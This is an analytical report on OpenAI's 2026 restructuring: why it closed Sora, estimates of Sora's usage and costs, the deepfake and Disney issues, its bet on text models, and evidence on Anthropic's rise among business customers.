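Illness caused two of these changes, so the reshuffle was not entirely strategic, but it gave Brockman much more responsibility. He had taken temporary charge of the product overhaul on 19 March and of security on 24 March. Now he ran the product organization as well as the "scaling" group, which he already led. He told Kantrowitz that he had spent most of the previous 18 months on computing infrastructure and on supporting the teams that train models. He therefore knew how few chips OpenAI had to spare for the products he now ran, which competed for them.

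Simo did not return to the role for long, if at all. She stepped down in early July, Fortune (2026) later reported.

### The departures of 17 April

Two weeks after the reshuffle, three senior people announced on the same Friday that they were leaving. Kevin Weil had joined OpenAI in 2024 as chief product officer and later founded OpenAI for Science. Bill Peebles had led Sora. Srinivas Narayanan was chief technology officer for business applications.

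The cuts are an obvious explanation for the first two departures, since OpenAI had just broken up or closed both people's projects. Weil's farewell message was warm and didn't criticize the company. Peebles came closer to disagreeing with OpenAI's recent decision to organize research around its main products. He credited Sora with setting off industry-wide investment in AI video, and argued that such research needs protection from a company's main product priorities.

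Narayanan worked on products for businesses, the area OpenAI was trying to expand, so the closing of side projects can't easily explain why he left.

### Different reasons for different audiences

In March, Simo spoke to staff largely about the threat from Anthropic. She said it was winning the customers OpenAI wanted and that OpenAI had to respond quickly. Neither OpenAI's 31 March statement nor Dresser's 8 April open letter to business customers mentions Anthropic. When Kantrowitz asked about the rivalry, Brockman conceded that OpenAI had fallen behind in making its coding tools work well on real companies' messy code, but said it had since caught up.

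The leaked remarks are probably closer to what the leadership thought, but Simo also had a reason to stress the danger, because employees will give up projects they like more readily if they believe a competitor is winning.

OpenAI also changed how it explained the problem with its scattered products. In the memo, Simo wrote that too many apps had slowed the company's work. Twelve days later, OpenAI told the public that "users do not want disconnected tools". Dresser wrote that businesses were tired of AI products that couldn't work together. All of these explanations may be true, since a company that builds its apps separately will tend to give customers apps that don't fit together. But the memo leaves little doubt that OpenAI also wanted to simplify its own work.

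OpenAI described its compute differently to investors and podcast listeners. Investors mostly heard about what OpenAI called, in its funding announcement, a "strategic advantage" in access to compute that would help it grow. When Altman and Brockman explained the cuts on podcasts, they talked about not having enough compute. "It's always about compute," Altman said in his first interview after the Sora decision, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. OpenAI could well have had more compute than most of its rivals and still too little for its plans.

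Altman also gave a more hopeful reason. He said OpenAI had several times needed to stop good projects because it saw that something else was about to work very well. For example, he said, it had shut down its robotics work, among other things, for GPT-3, the text model it released in 2020. He expected a similar leap from the next models and the agents built on them. After interviewing Codex's leaders, who were also optimistic, Heath (2026) reported in *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* that OpenAI was moving resources because coding agents were becoming useful for much more than code.

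It is less clear whether OpenAI was turning from consumers to businesses. Simo told staff that productivity mattered "particularly" for business. When Kantrowitz suggested that OpenAI was making such a switch, Brockman rejected the idea and said the company was choosing the applications that mattered most and would reinforce each other. One of his two priorities, the personal assistant, is plainly meant for consumers too. But his priorities left out entertainment and creative expression, the part of the consumer business that included Sora. So OpenAI was keeping its consumers and hoping that more of them would use ChatGPT for work.

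The Journal described the closure of Sora as one of several steps toward business and coding ahead of a possible IPO as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, in a passage quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026). OpenAI did not give the IPO as a reason in its funding statement or in Dresser's letter, and CNBC's source for the same timing warned that it could change. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to drop a costly product with little income, but a chip shortage alone would have given OpenAI much the same reason.

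## Why did OpenAI close Sora and concentrate on text models?

Millions of people tried Sora in the fall of 2025, and most of them soon lost interest. By March 2026 the app was losing money and using chips that OpenAI wanted for a new language model, and the Sora team was about to start training another expensive video model. OpenAI's leaders had also decided that the GPT models behind ChatGPT were more likely to lead to AGI than video models. Sora's researchers continued a version of their work for robotics.

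### How many people used Sora

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024, as a model without an app. Its clips, such as woolly mammoths crossing a snowy field, looked startlingly real at the time. OpenAI released the model to the public ten months later. By then, VentureBeat noted, Runway, Luma, Kling and Minimax had all released impressive rivals. OpenAI launched the social app with a second model, Sora 2, on 30 September 2025. The app reached a million downloads in five days, even though it ran only on iPhones and required an invitation.

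The monthly figures below are estimates by Appfigures, a company that tracks app stores. The figures up to January come from Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*, and the February figure comes from TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s Sora was the creepiest app on your phone* (2026).

| Month | Downloads worldwide (millions) | Running total (millions) |
|---|---|---|
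| September 2025 (launch day only) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| October 2025 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| November 2025 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| December 2025 | 2.2 | 8.4 |
| January 2026 | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| February 2026 | 1.1 | 10.7 |

Later reports, such as ProPakistani's (2026), put the November peak at 3.33 million downloads. iPhone downloads were already falling by then, but the Android version that OpenAI released early that month added 1.4 million, according to Sherwood News.

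Download counts don't show how many people kept using Sora. The best source for that is *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article that cites the traffic-measuring company Similarweb. It reports that the number of users worldwide peaked at roughly a million soon after the launch, then fell to less than 500,000.

Jin and Toonkel don't say whether these are daily, weekly or monthly users. Kotaku calls them daily users, and so does *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. They are probably right. A monthly peak of one million would make little sense, because about 2.5 million people downloaded Sora in October alone, and anyone who opens an app once in a month counts as a monthly user. In *Why Sora failed* (Asplund, 2026), the research firm Sacra put Sora's monthly users at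 about 5 million.

People had downloaded Sora nearly 11 million times by the end of February. If fewer than 500,000 people opened the app on a typical day, it had less than one daily user for every twenty downloads.

People spent very little inside the Sora app. Appfigures estimated the total at $2.1 million over the app's whole life, TechCrunch reported, or about $12,000 a day. An older figure of $1.4 million was still circulating in March. The estimate leaves out what developers paid to use Sora through the API and income from ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers, whose plans included better access to Sora. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, subscriptions brought in most of Sora's revenue, but nobody can say how many people subscribed for the videos.

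### Why video takes so much computing power

ChatGPT reads a question and then writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token takes one pass through the model's network, so a 600-token answer takes about 600 passes. Because the model keeps its earlier results in memory, each pass processes only one token.

Sora used a different method called diffusion, which works on the whole clip at once. In outline:

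1. The system treats the clip as a large set of small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture for a few frames.
2. It fills every block with random noise.
3. The model estimates which part of the noise doesn't belong in a video that fits the user's description, and removes a little of it from every block.
4. It repeats the third step dozens of times, until a clear video remains.
5. A separate network turns the finished blocks into pixels.

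In the third step, the model also compares blocks from different parts of the clip, because a ball thrown in the first second has to land in the right place in the third, and a face has to stay the same throughout. If the model compares every block with every other, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of blocks, so doubling the length of a clip quadruples this part of the work.

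OpenAI hasn't published the settings for Sora 2, so this estimate of its workload uses settings typical of other video models. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second and 1280 by 720 resolution contains about 220 million pixels. If each block covers 16 by 16 pixels over four frames, the clip has 216,000 blocks. If the model makes 50 passes over the clip, it processes nearly 11 million blocks, while a short chat involves fewer than a thousand tokens.

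The gap in cost is much smaller than these numbers suggest, partly because leading text models tend to be larger and use more computation per token. Prices are a better guide. OpenAI charged developers $1 for a ten-second Sora 2 clip and $3 for one from the more advanced Sora 2 Pro. A short chatbot exchange costs about one cent at GPT-5.4 prices, so a basic clip cost about a hundred times as much. Asplund gives the same ratio for the computing power that video and text require.

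Coding can also use a lot of compute. The racing game that Codex built from a single request would have cost a customer between $1.75 and $105, and even the low figure is more than the price of a basic Sora clip. OpenAI was happy to encourage that kind of use because companies will pay for working software, whereas hardly anyone was paying for the clips in the Sora app.

### Did Sora lose $1 million a day or $15 million?

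Two very different figures for Sora's costs are in circulation, and OpenAI has confirmed neither.

The higher one comes from Forbes (2025), published on 10 November, near the height of Sora's popularity. It starts from the cost of a single ten-second clip. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, assumed that each clip took a total of about 40 minutes of GPU time, usually split among four GPUs (the chips that run AI models) working at once. Renting a GPU cost just under $2 an hour, so a clip cost about $1.30. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis thought this reasonable.

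Forbes then estimated the number of clips by assuming that a quarter of an estimated 4.5 million users posted an average of ten videos a day. That would be 11.3 million videos a day, at a cost of nearly $15 million.

Forbes made clear that this was a rough estimate. It wrote that OpenAI "could be" spending "as much as" this amount, and that OpenAI had declined to provide usage data or comment on the result. Others stated the figure as fact. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026) says that Sora "cost $15 million a day to run". Asplund did the same in April 2026, five months after Forbes had calculated the figure and long after most users had left.

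The lower figure comes from the Journal article, in which "a person familiar with the matter" says Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. The article relies on this one anonymous source and doesn't say what period the figure covers or what the loss includes. But the source may have seen OpenAI's accounts, whereas Forbes had to guess.

The table compares what each figure would require. It treats each figure as entirely the cost of making clips at $1.30 each, which is reasonable because the app's income was so small. The last row assumes each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, and compares the total with the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had in 2025.

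| | $1 million a day | $15 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Clips a day | 770,000 | 11.5 million |
| Clips per user, with 1 million daily users | 0.8 | 11.5 |
| Clips per user, with 500,000 daily users | 1.5 | 23 |
| Chips running day and night | about 21,000 | about 320,000 |
| Share of OpenAI's compute | under 2% | about 25% |

The $1 million figure is much more plausible. Most people on a video app watch more than they make, so an average of one clip per user per day is far more believable than 23. OpenAI is also unlikely to have given a quarter of its computing power to a free app while its president was complaining that he couldn't launch new features.

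Forbes's main mistake was probably overestimating the number of users. It quoted an Appfigures estimate of 4 million downloads by the end of October (later Appfigures figures suggest about 3 million), so its 4.5 million users must have included nearly everyone who had ever installed the app. Using Similarweb's peak of one million users instead, with the other assumptions unchanged, lowers the estimated cost to about $3.3 million a day.

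OpenAI also reduced the number of free clips. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* reported that the limit in the fall was 30 a day, so a user who made all of them could cost the company $39 in a day, almost twice the monthly price of ChatGPT Plus. DeepLearning.AI's article gives the later limit as about five. If a quarter of 500,000 users made five clips each, the cost would be about $800,000 a day, which is close to the Journal's figure but still depends on the guess that a quarter of users made videos.

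Even at the lower cost of $1 million a day, OpenAI would have lost about $175 million between Sora's launch and the announcement of its closure, more than 80 times what people had spent in the app. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, had written on 30 October that its economics were "completely unsustainable". The API may not have reduced the losses much, since developers paid $1 for a basic clip, less than Mathivanan's estimate of what it cost to make.

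### Deepfakes and copyright

Sora users could let others put their recorded likeness into videos. Altman allowed this, and users made many strange and sometimes violent videos of him, which didn't seem to bother him.

Sora users also made videos of people who had not agreed to appear. Some showed Martin Luther King Jr. giving speeches about the video game Fortnite. After his estate complained, OpenAI announced that it had removed his likeness. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) names Michael Jackson and the children's television host Mister Rogers among the other dead celebrities whom users put in outlandish scenes. OpenAI restricted such videos only after protests from families and an actors' union. Advocacy groups and academics also warned about realistic deepfakes and about sexual or humiliating images of people who had not consented.

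Copyright caused similar trouble. OpenAI's early restrictions were loose, and users quickly made clips of characters such as SpongeBob and Pikachu. The company also lost a court fight with Cameo, which sells personal video messages from celebrities, over the name of the face-recording feature, "cameos".

When OpenAI previewed the app to staff in late September, some employees objected that a social network designed to hold people's attention would harm the company's brand, and others worried about safety, according to Jin and Toonkel.

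In *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Peebles responded to the safety concerns by arguing that OpenAI should release technology like Sora gradually so that society could adapt, instead of "dropping bombshells on the world" later. His argument has some force, because other companies were building similar models and people would have encountered convincing fake video eventually. Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that fights deceptive AI, thinks the release did lasting harm. He told Field that Sora had "normalized a world" in which people can't tell whether what they see is real, including comedy and war footage. He was also angry that OpenAI closed Sora for business reasons and not because of the harm.

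### The Disney deal

In December 2025 OpenAI found a partner that could ease the copyright problem and bring in money. Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora over several years, become a major OpenAI customer, and invest $1 billion in the company. Fans would make short videos with the characters, and Disney would show a selection on its streaming service, Disney+. The day before the announcement, Disney had sent Google a letter accusing it of infringing its copyrights on a huge scale. The OpenAI agreement gave Disney a way to show that AI companies could pay for characters rather than use them without permission.

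In February, Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, told investors that Sora videos would soon appear on Disney+. The companies were also discussing the use of ChatGPT across Disney, and OpenAI had begun testing a business version of Sora, which Disney hoped to introduce as early as the spring. Selected executives would be able to use it for work such as marketing campaigns and special effects without OpenAI seeing the results. In March, OpenAI was weeks away from being able to license such tools to Hollywood studios.

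Then OpenAI closed Sora. Many of Disney's executives learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did. Disney never paid the $1 billion. It said publicly that it respected OpenAI's decision to leave video generation, but Jin and Toonkel described the relationship at the end of March as effectively dormant. Disney was by then talking to more than a dozen other companies about AI tools. In his first interview after the decision, however, Altman said that the two companies were still discussing how they might work together.

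The Disney deal would not have solved Sora's main problem. Disney's characters might have brought people back to the app, but more users making free videos would have raised costs. A business version with paying customers was more promising, but OpenAI gave that up too.

### When Sora stopped working

OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the closing date for the API. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's official list of models it is withdrawing, gives the September date for every version of Sora 2 and for the interface that developers used to request videos. The list recommends replacements for most retired models but none for Sora, because OpenAI had no other video model to offer.

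The API very probably closed on schedule, but the evidence is indirect. On 12 October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* said that OpenAI had "canned both the model and the TikTok-like app". As the headline suggests, OpenAI was by then considering bringing Sora back.

### Spud, the model that needed the chips

In March, OpenAI finished pretraining a language model code-named Spud. It released the model as GPT-5.5 on 23 April (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026), a week after Anthropic released its latest model. Developers got API access on 24 April.

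*Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the model as a way to get work done. According to OpenAI, users could give it a messy task with several parts, and it would write code, analyze data, make documents and spreadsheets, and move between programs until it had finished. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud”* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Brockman called the model "a beginning point" for a series of models that could act for their users.

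Several news outlets reported that OpenAI moved Sora's chips to the language model Spud. Most of that capacity was probably for running Spud rather than training it, because OpenAI had already finished pretraining the model by 24 March, and Jin and Toonkel write that the company needed the computing power for the coding and business products that would run on it. Some later training may still have been going on. According to a DeepLearning.AI article that draws on the Journal, OpenAI moved the chips before it announced the closure. It can't have moved all of them, because the Sora app was still running when GPT-5.5 came out.

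OpenAI also saved the chips it would have used to train its next video model. The Sora team was about to start training this model, which would have made videos inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI cancelled it after working out the cost. Training a video model is expensive for much the same reason as running one, since the model has to process an enormous amount of video to learn how things look and move.

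### Why OpenAI bet on text

"Text models" is a loose name for the GPT series, since these models can also handle images and speech. OpenAI pretrains them all to predict text, then uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from whether it succeeded. A "reasoning" model trained this way writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Reinforcement learning works especially well for mathematics and programming because a computer can often check the result.

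A video model learns to turn noise into moving pictures. Practice is harder to arrange than for a text model, because there is rarely a single correct video of, say, a dog on a beach. Better video also doesn't help Codex fix a program, while an improvement to the GPT series can benefit ChatGPT, Codex and the API at once.

Sora belonged to a "world simulation" group outside the core research team that built the language models. The group kept its work so private that some former employees called it a startup within a startup. OpenAI's researchers could see on an internal dashboard how the company divided its chips, and some were surprised at how many went to Sora, which neither earned much nor improved the language models.

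Brockman gave Kantrowitz much the same reason in April. He praised the Sora models but called them "a different branch of the tech tree", and said that OpenAI could hardly sustain two branches with limited compute. He compared the company's efforts to arrows that cancel out unless someone lines them up. He was also sure that models trained mainly on text would lead to AGI, and said OpenAI had "definitively answered" the long-debated question of whether such models could really understand the world.

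Brockman's claim is much too strong for the evidence he offered, which was mostly about science and code. A model can solve a hard physics problem on paper and still be unable to work out how to pick up a cup. But to justify the decision, Brockman only had to show that another chip used for GPT models would do OpenAI more good than one used for Sora, and in April 2026 that was fairly easy to show.

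When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text, Brockman answered, "absolutely, yes". He thought the company had to make a bet anyway.

### The case for video and world models

OpenAI had itself argued the opposite in its launch announcement for Sora 2, which said that systems able to simulate the world would be "critical" for training AI that deeply understands physical reality. Researchers call such a system a world model. It predicts how a scene will change, such as what will happen to a glass if someone pushes it off a table.

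The argument for video models is that text leaves out much of what people know about the physical world. People rarely write down how cloth folds or how far a full cup can tilt before it spills, because everyone already knows, but videos show these things. A model that learns some of the underlying rules will be better at predicting what comes next in a video. OpenAI reported that the first Sora had begun to learn such rules, and that as the model grew, it started to keep track of objects that passed out of view. A robot with a good world model could test an action in simulation before performing it, which is faster and causes less damage. If general intelligence includes acting in the physical world, a company that ignores video may be leaving out something essential.

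Even someone who believes in world models could think the Sora app was a poor way to build one. A video can look right and still get the physics wrong, because viewers overlook many errors if the picture is pretty. A model built to entertain people also has to use much of its capacity on lighting, texture and faces, which matter little to a robot.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Sora's researchers would keep working on world simulation to advance robotics. Brockman called robotics "clearly" a transformative use of AI that was still at the research stage, so his disagreement with the case for video was mostly about timing. However, a research group without a product will find it harder to compete for chips with teams that have paying customers.

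Google continued with both. Its Veo models generate video, and in August 2025 its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, presented Genie 3, a world model that creates scenes a user can move around in. But Google was in a much better position to do this than OpenAI. It owns YouTube, which gives it a vast supply of video and data on what people watch, while OpenAI had to look for material through deals with companies such as Shutterstock. Google can also pay for the chips with the large profits from its other businesses. Asplund points out that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Kuaishou, which makes the Kling video model, have similar advantages.

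By the time OpenAI announced the closure, these companies were also ahead on quality. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th for making video from text on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. OpenAI would have had to spend heavily just to catch up.

Another objection to the closure is that video could have made money if OpenAI had sold it differently. Asplund estimates annualized revenue of $300 million for Higgsfield, which sells video tools to online creators, and $146 million for Synthesia, which sells to businesses. He thinks Sora lacked the editing tools that make AI video useful, though OpenAI added an editor on 19 March, five days before the announcement. Interest in video AI recovered later in the year, and in October The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* described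 a "quiet renaissance" in the field. By then, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* had reported that Peebles was starting a company with Katzenberg, a Hollywood producer, to train video models for filmmakers.

These businesses are small by OpenAI's standards. Higgsfield's $300 million would have added little more than 1% to OpenAI's revenue in March 2026. A startup can do very well on that much, but it was hardly enough to justify a second line of models at OpenAI while Anthropic was winning the business customers OpenAI wanted most.

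### Which reasons mattered most

Weak use and bad publicity made Sora easy to cut, but they don't explain why OpenAI cut it on 24 March. People had been leaving Sora for months, and the loudest complaints about deepfakes came in the fall of 2025. Yet OpenAI was still improving Sora in the middle of March. It added longer clips and higher resolution to the API on 12 March, and the editor followed a week later, TechInformed reported. Executives were already looking for ways to pull back, but the people building Sora evidently expected it to continue.

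The demand for chips had changed. Spud was almost ready, Simo had just told the company to put coding and business first, and the Sora team wanted to begin an expensive training run. The existing app probably mattered less to the decision than most accounts suggest. If it really lost about $1 million a day, it used roughly 2% of OpenAI's compute, and freeing that would have been useful but would not have greatly increased the supply for Codex. The new video model would have needed more. Without it, Sora would have fallen further behind its rivals, so OpenAI had little reason to keep the old model running once it had decided against training another.

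Still, compute alone can't explain the choice, because everything at OpenAI uses compute. If Sora had kept growing as ChatGPT did, Altman would surely have found the chips for it. OpenAI kept image generation, which people used heavily and which ran on the GPT architecture. By March, Sora was not heavily used, and it ran on a different architecture.

The planned IPO probably added pressure, as Jin and Toonkel say. Closing Sora may have improved OpenAI's image with investors more than its finances, since investors could reasonably ask why a company short of chips was giving away videos. The savings were too small to explain the pressure. A loss of $1 million a day comes to about $90 million a quarter, less than 1% of the more than $12 billion that Forbes said OpenAI lost in a single quarter.

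Legal risk seems the weakest of the four explanations. OpenAI had responded to the complaints with restrictions and had signed a license with one of the most protective copyright owners. It also kept offering image generation, which raises many of the same problems with copyright and fake pictures of real people.

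## How strong was the competition from Anthropic?

By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was winning business customers much faster than OpenAI, and in April its reported revenue passed OpenAI's. The size of its lead is hard to determine because the two companies count some sales differently and every outside measure leaves out part of the market. OpenAI was still far ahead among consumers, where Google was the main rival gaining on it.

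### Anthropic's narrower business

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Like OpenAI, it sold subscriptions to a chatbot and charged other companies by the token for its models, but it had no video app, shopping service or hardware project competing for its chips. Its main product for programmers was Claude Code, a coding agent like Codex. In January 2026 it released Cowork, a similar agent for documents, spreadsheets and other office work. Axios wrote in March that Anthropic's coding tools had impressed developers first and that its agents for office tasks were slowly winning over everyone else.

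Coding was a good place to start because businesses were already spending heavily on AI coding tools. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimated that companies spent $4 billion on these tools in 2025, up from $550 million the year before. That was 55% of what they spent on AI built for a particular department, compared with 10% for IT, the next largest category.

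Programmers' time is expensive, and they can test whether code works, so a company can judge fairly quickly what a coding tool is worth. Programmers also tend to try tools on their own before bringing them to their employers. Tully and colleagues report that Cursor, a startup whose coding tool runs on Claude and other models, reached $200 million in revenue before it hired anyone to sell to large companies.

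The bills can also grow very large. In November 2025, Ramp noted in *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* that most of what businesses pay AI model companies is for API use, often by engineers, rather than for chatbots. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that enterprise customers were now paying API prices for staff plans too, and that some were surprised at how much their staff had used.

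### Ramp's payment records

Ramp provides corporate cards and software for paying bills, so it can see which of its customers pay an AI company. Its monthly index measures the share of businesses that made at least one such payment that month. By June 2026, the sample included more than 70,000 American businesses.

In May, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in April. A month later, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) introduced a new method meant to better capture payments from larger companies. The figures from the two methods are not comparable, so the table lists them separately. The new-method figures for April are the May figures minus the changes Ramp reported for May.

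| Month | Method | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Old | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| February 2026 | Old | about 35% | 24.4% |
| March 2026 | Old | 35.2% | 30.6% |
| April 2026 | Old | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| April 2026 | New | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| May 2026 | New | 39.5% | 41.0% |
| June 2026 | New | 39.5% | 42.4% |

Under the new method, OpenAI was still slightly ahead in April, and Anthropic passed it in May. The old method evidently missed more of OpenAI's customers than of Anthropic's. Headlines such as Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) were therefore probably a month early, though this makes little difference to the trend.

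Most of Anthropic's gain did not come from businesses dropping OpenAI. On the old method, Anthropic gained 20 points between October and April, while OpenAI lost only 3.5. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found that 52% of the businesses using either company used both. If that held in April, about seven in ten of OpenAI's customers on Ramp were also paying Anthropic.

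OpenAI was doing worse among companies buying AI tools for the first time. In March, Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reported from Ramp's data that Anthropic was getting more than 73% of these companies' spending. Ten weeks earlier the two had split it evenly, and in early December OpenAI had led 60 to 40. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* says Anthropic won about 70% of contests for new customers, so Axios may have mistaken a share of customers for a share of spending. First-time buyers were also a small group, since the share of businesses on Ramp that paid for any AI rose by less than three percentage points between October and February.

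Anthropic was strongest where businesses already used AI most. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) shows it ahead of OpenAI in March among information companies, including software firms (63% to 54%), as well as in finance, professional services and firms with venture capital funding. OpenAI led in every other sector. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, expected those sectors to move toward Anthropic too, because in his data the wider market usually followed early adopters a few months later.

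Kharazian did not think Claude Code was winning on quality alone. He considered Codex roughly comparable and cheaper. He suggested, half-seriously, that Anthropic had become cool. OpenAI had faced a backlash over an agreement with the Defense Department, while adoption of Anthropic's products kept rising even after the department designated the company a security risk.

#### What Ramp cannot show

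Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) describes the company's customers as more "tech-forward" than American businesses in general. Its estimate of AI use, 50.4%, was far above the government's 18.9%, partly because the government asks businesses whether they use AI, while Ramp looks for payments. Ramp's index also misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, which probably lowers OpenAI's figure more than Anthropic's, since OpenAI has far more individual users.

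The bigger problem is that the index counts a company with one $20 subscription the same as a company with a $1 million bill. Ramp also publishes each AI company's share of token spending among customers who connect their AI accounts to one of its products. In late September 2026, Anthropic had 51% of this spending and OpenAI had 44%. A month later, the split was 61% to 35%. Shares of customers rarely move that fast. But this sample is small, and Ramp warns that it doesn't represent all its customers.

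### Similarweb's traffic data

Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT's share of worldwide visits to AI chatbot sites fell from 76.4% in mid-2025 to 52.7% in late May 2026, PPC Land reported. Gemini's share rose from 8.9% to 27.3% and Claude's from 1.6% to 8.9%.

Nearly all of Claude's rise came in 2026. Search Engine Journal puts its January share at only 2.0%. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* shows Claude's visits turning sharply upward in February, then roughly doubling in each of the next two months. Similarweb notes that such growth usually has a specific cause, like a new product, but does not identify one. ChatGPT's visits also grew over the year, but its share fell because its competitors grew faster.

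Similarweb's data is a poor measure of competition for business customers because it counts visits to the chatbots' websites and leaves out API use and assistants built into other software. Programmers often run Claude Code from a terminal, a text window for typing commands, so someone could use it all day without appearing in these figures. The data is more useful for the consumer market, where Gemini gained 18 points in a year and Claude gained seven.

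### Surveys by the two companies' investors

Two venture capital firms asked business buyers what they used, and the firms' results differ in a way that raises suspicion of bias. Tully and colleagues work at Menlo Ventures, which TechBriefly (2025) describes as a substantial investor in Anthropic. They estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on model APIs in 2025, against 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. In 2023 OpenAI had 50% and Anthropic 12%.

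*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) describes a survey by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. In the survey, OpenAI received about 56% of spending. Of the companies surveyed, 78% regularly used OpenAI's models and 44% regularly used Anthropic's.

The investors' interests may have played some part, but the surveys also covered different people. Menlo surveyed about 500 American decision-makers and included startups that build products on the models. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed executives at 100 very large companies and excluded AI coding startups, which buy a great deal from Anthropic. Menlo's figures for shares of spending are also partly calculated. Its respondents reported how much of their work ran on each model, and Menlo weighted the answers by customer size and checked them against published financial figures.

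The surveys agree that Anthropic led in coding. Menlo put Anthropic's share of that market at 54% and OpenAI's at 21%. Wang and colleagues also found Anthropic ahead in software development, which is more convincing because their firm had invested in OpenAI. However, the most widely used coding tool at these large companies was Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. OpenAI led in general chatbots, searching company documents and customer support, which many companies had adopted early.

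Both surveys came out before the sharpest part of Anthropic's rise in 2026, so they can't show how large companies reacted to it.

### Revenue, gross and net

In March 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $25 billion and Anthropic's was $19 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, which summarizes The Information. OpenAI itself reported $24 billion at the end of that month. In early April, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had passed $30 billion, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic had therefore added more than $11 billion in about a month, while OpenAI's revenue had hardly changed.

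Some disputed that Anthropic was ahead. On 14 April, *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections* (Nusca, 2026) put both companies at around $2 billion a month in revenue, though Anthropic's latest figure implied at least $2.5 billion. The dispute is mostly over sales through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, because Anthropic counts these sales in full and OpenAI does not.

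Suppose a bank buys $100 worth of an AI model through a cloud company, which keeps $20 and passes on $80. With gross accounting, the AI company books $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. With net accounting, it books $80 of revenue and leaves out the expense. The AI company receives $80 either way, so gross accounting makes its revenue look 25% larger but does not change its profit.

OpenAI's actual terms with Microsoft make the contrast much bigger. OpenAI gets only about 20% of such sales, so $100 from a customer adds about $20 to its revenue. But OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its own revenue. The Decoder notes that OpenAI reports its revenue before deducting that payment, so its figure also includes some money that goes to a partner.

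### Dresser's memo

On Sunday, 12 April, Denise Dresser sent OpenAI's staff a memo about its sales strategy, which The Verge obtained. She attacked Anthropic at length, writing that its story rested on fear, restriction and the idea that a small elite should control AI. She also wrote that Anthropic's "accounting treatment" made its revenue "look bigger than it is", by about $8 billion.

Anthropic had no immediate comment, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). In September a person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to net accounting would lower the company's revenue by only 6% to 10%. Dresser's $8 billion would have been about 27% of the $30 billion Anthropic reported in April.

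The table applies the competing estimates to the April figures, assuming that the 6% to 10% also held in the spring. In the last row, OpenAI's revenue includes an additional $8 billion, the upper estimate that Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*.

| How to count | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| As each company reported | $24 billion | $30 billion |
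| Both net, by Dresser's estimate | $24 billion | $22 billion |
| Both net, by the estimate Axios reported | $24 billion | $27–28 billion |
| Both gross, by Albergotti's source | up to $32 billion | $30 billion |

Dresser's figure looks too high if cloud companies keep about 20% of sales, as in the example above. At that rate, they would have to sell $40 billion of Claude a year to keep $8 billion, and Anthropic's total revenue was only a little over $30 billion. She may have applied OpenAI's terms with Microsoft, under which the cloud company keeps 80%, so $10 billion of cloud sales would be enough. But that would show what Anthropic would report under OpenAI's contract rather than its own. The estimate Axios reported is much easier to explain, though its source may well have wanted Anthropic's revenue to look solid before its IPO.

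Dresser also argued that OpenAI's figures were closer to what a public company would have to report. According to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, OpenAI's figures did not quite meet that standard either.

Which company was ahead in April can depend on the accounting method, but accounting can't easily explain Anthropic's growth. Anthropic also counted cloud sales in full in March, so the rise from $19 billion to $30 billion must mostly reflect new business.

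### Where OpenAI was still ahead

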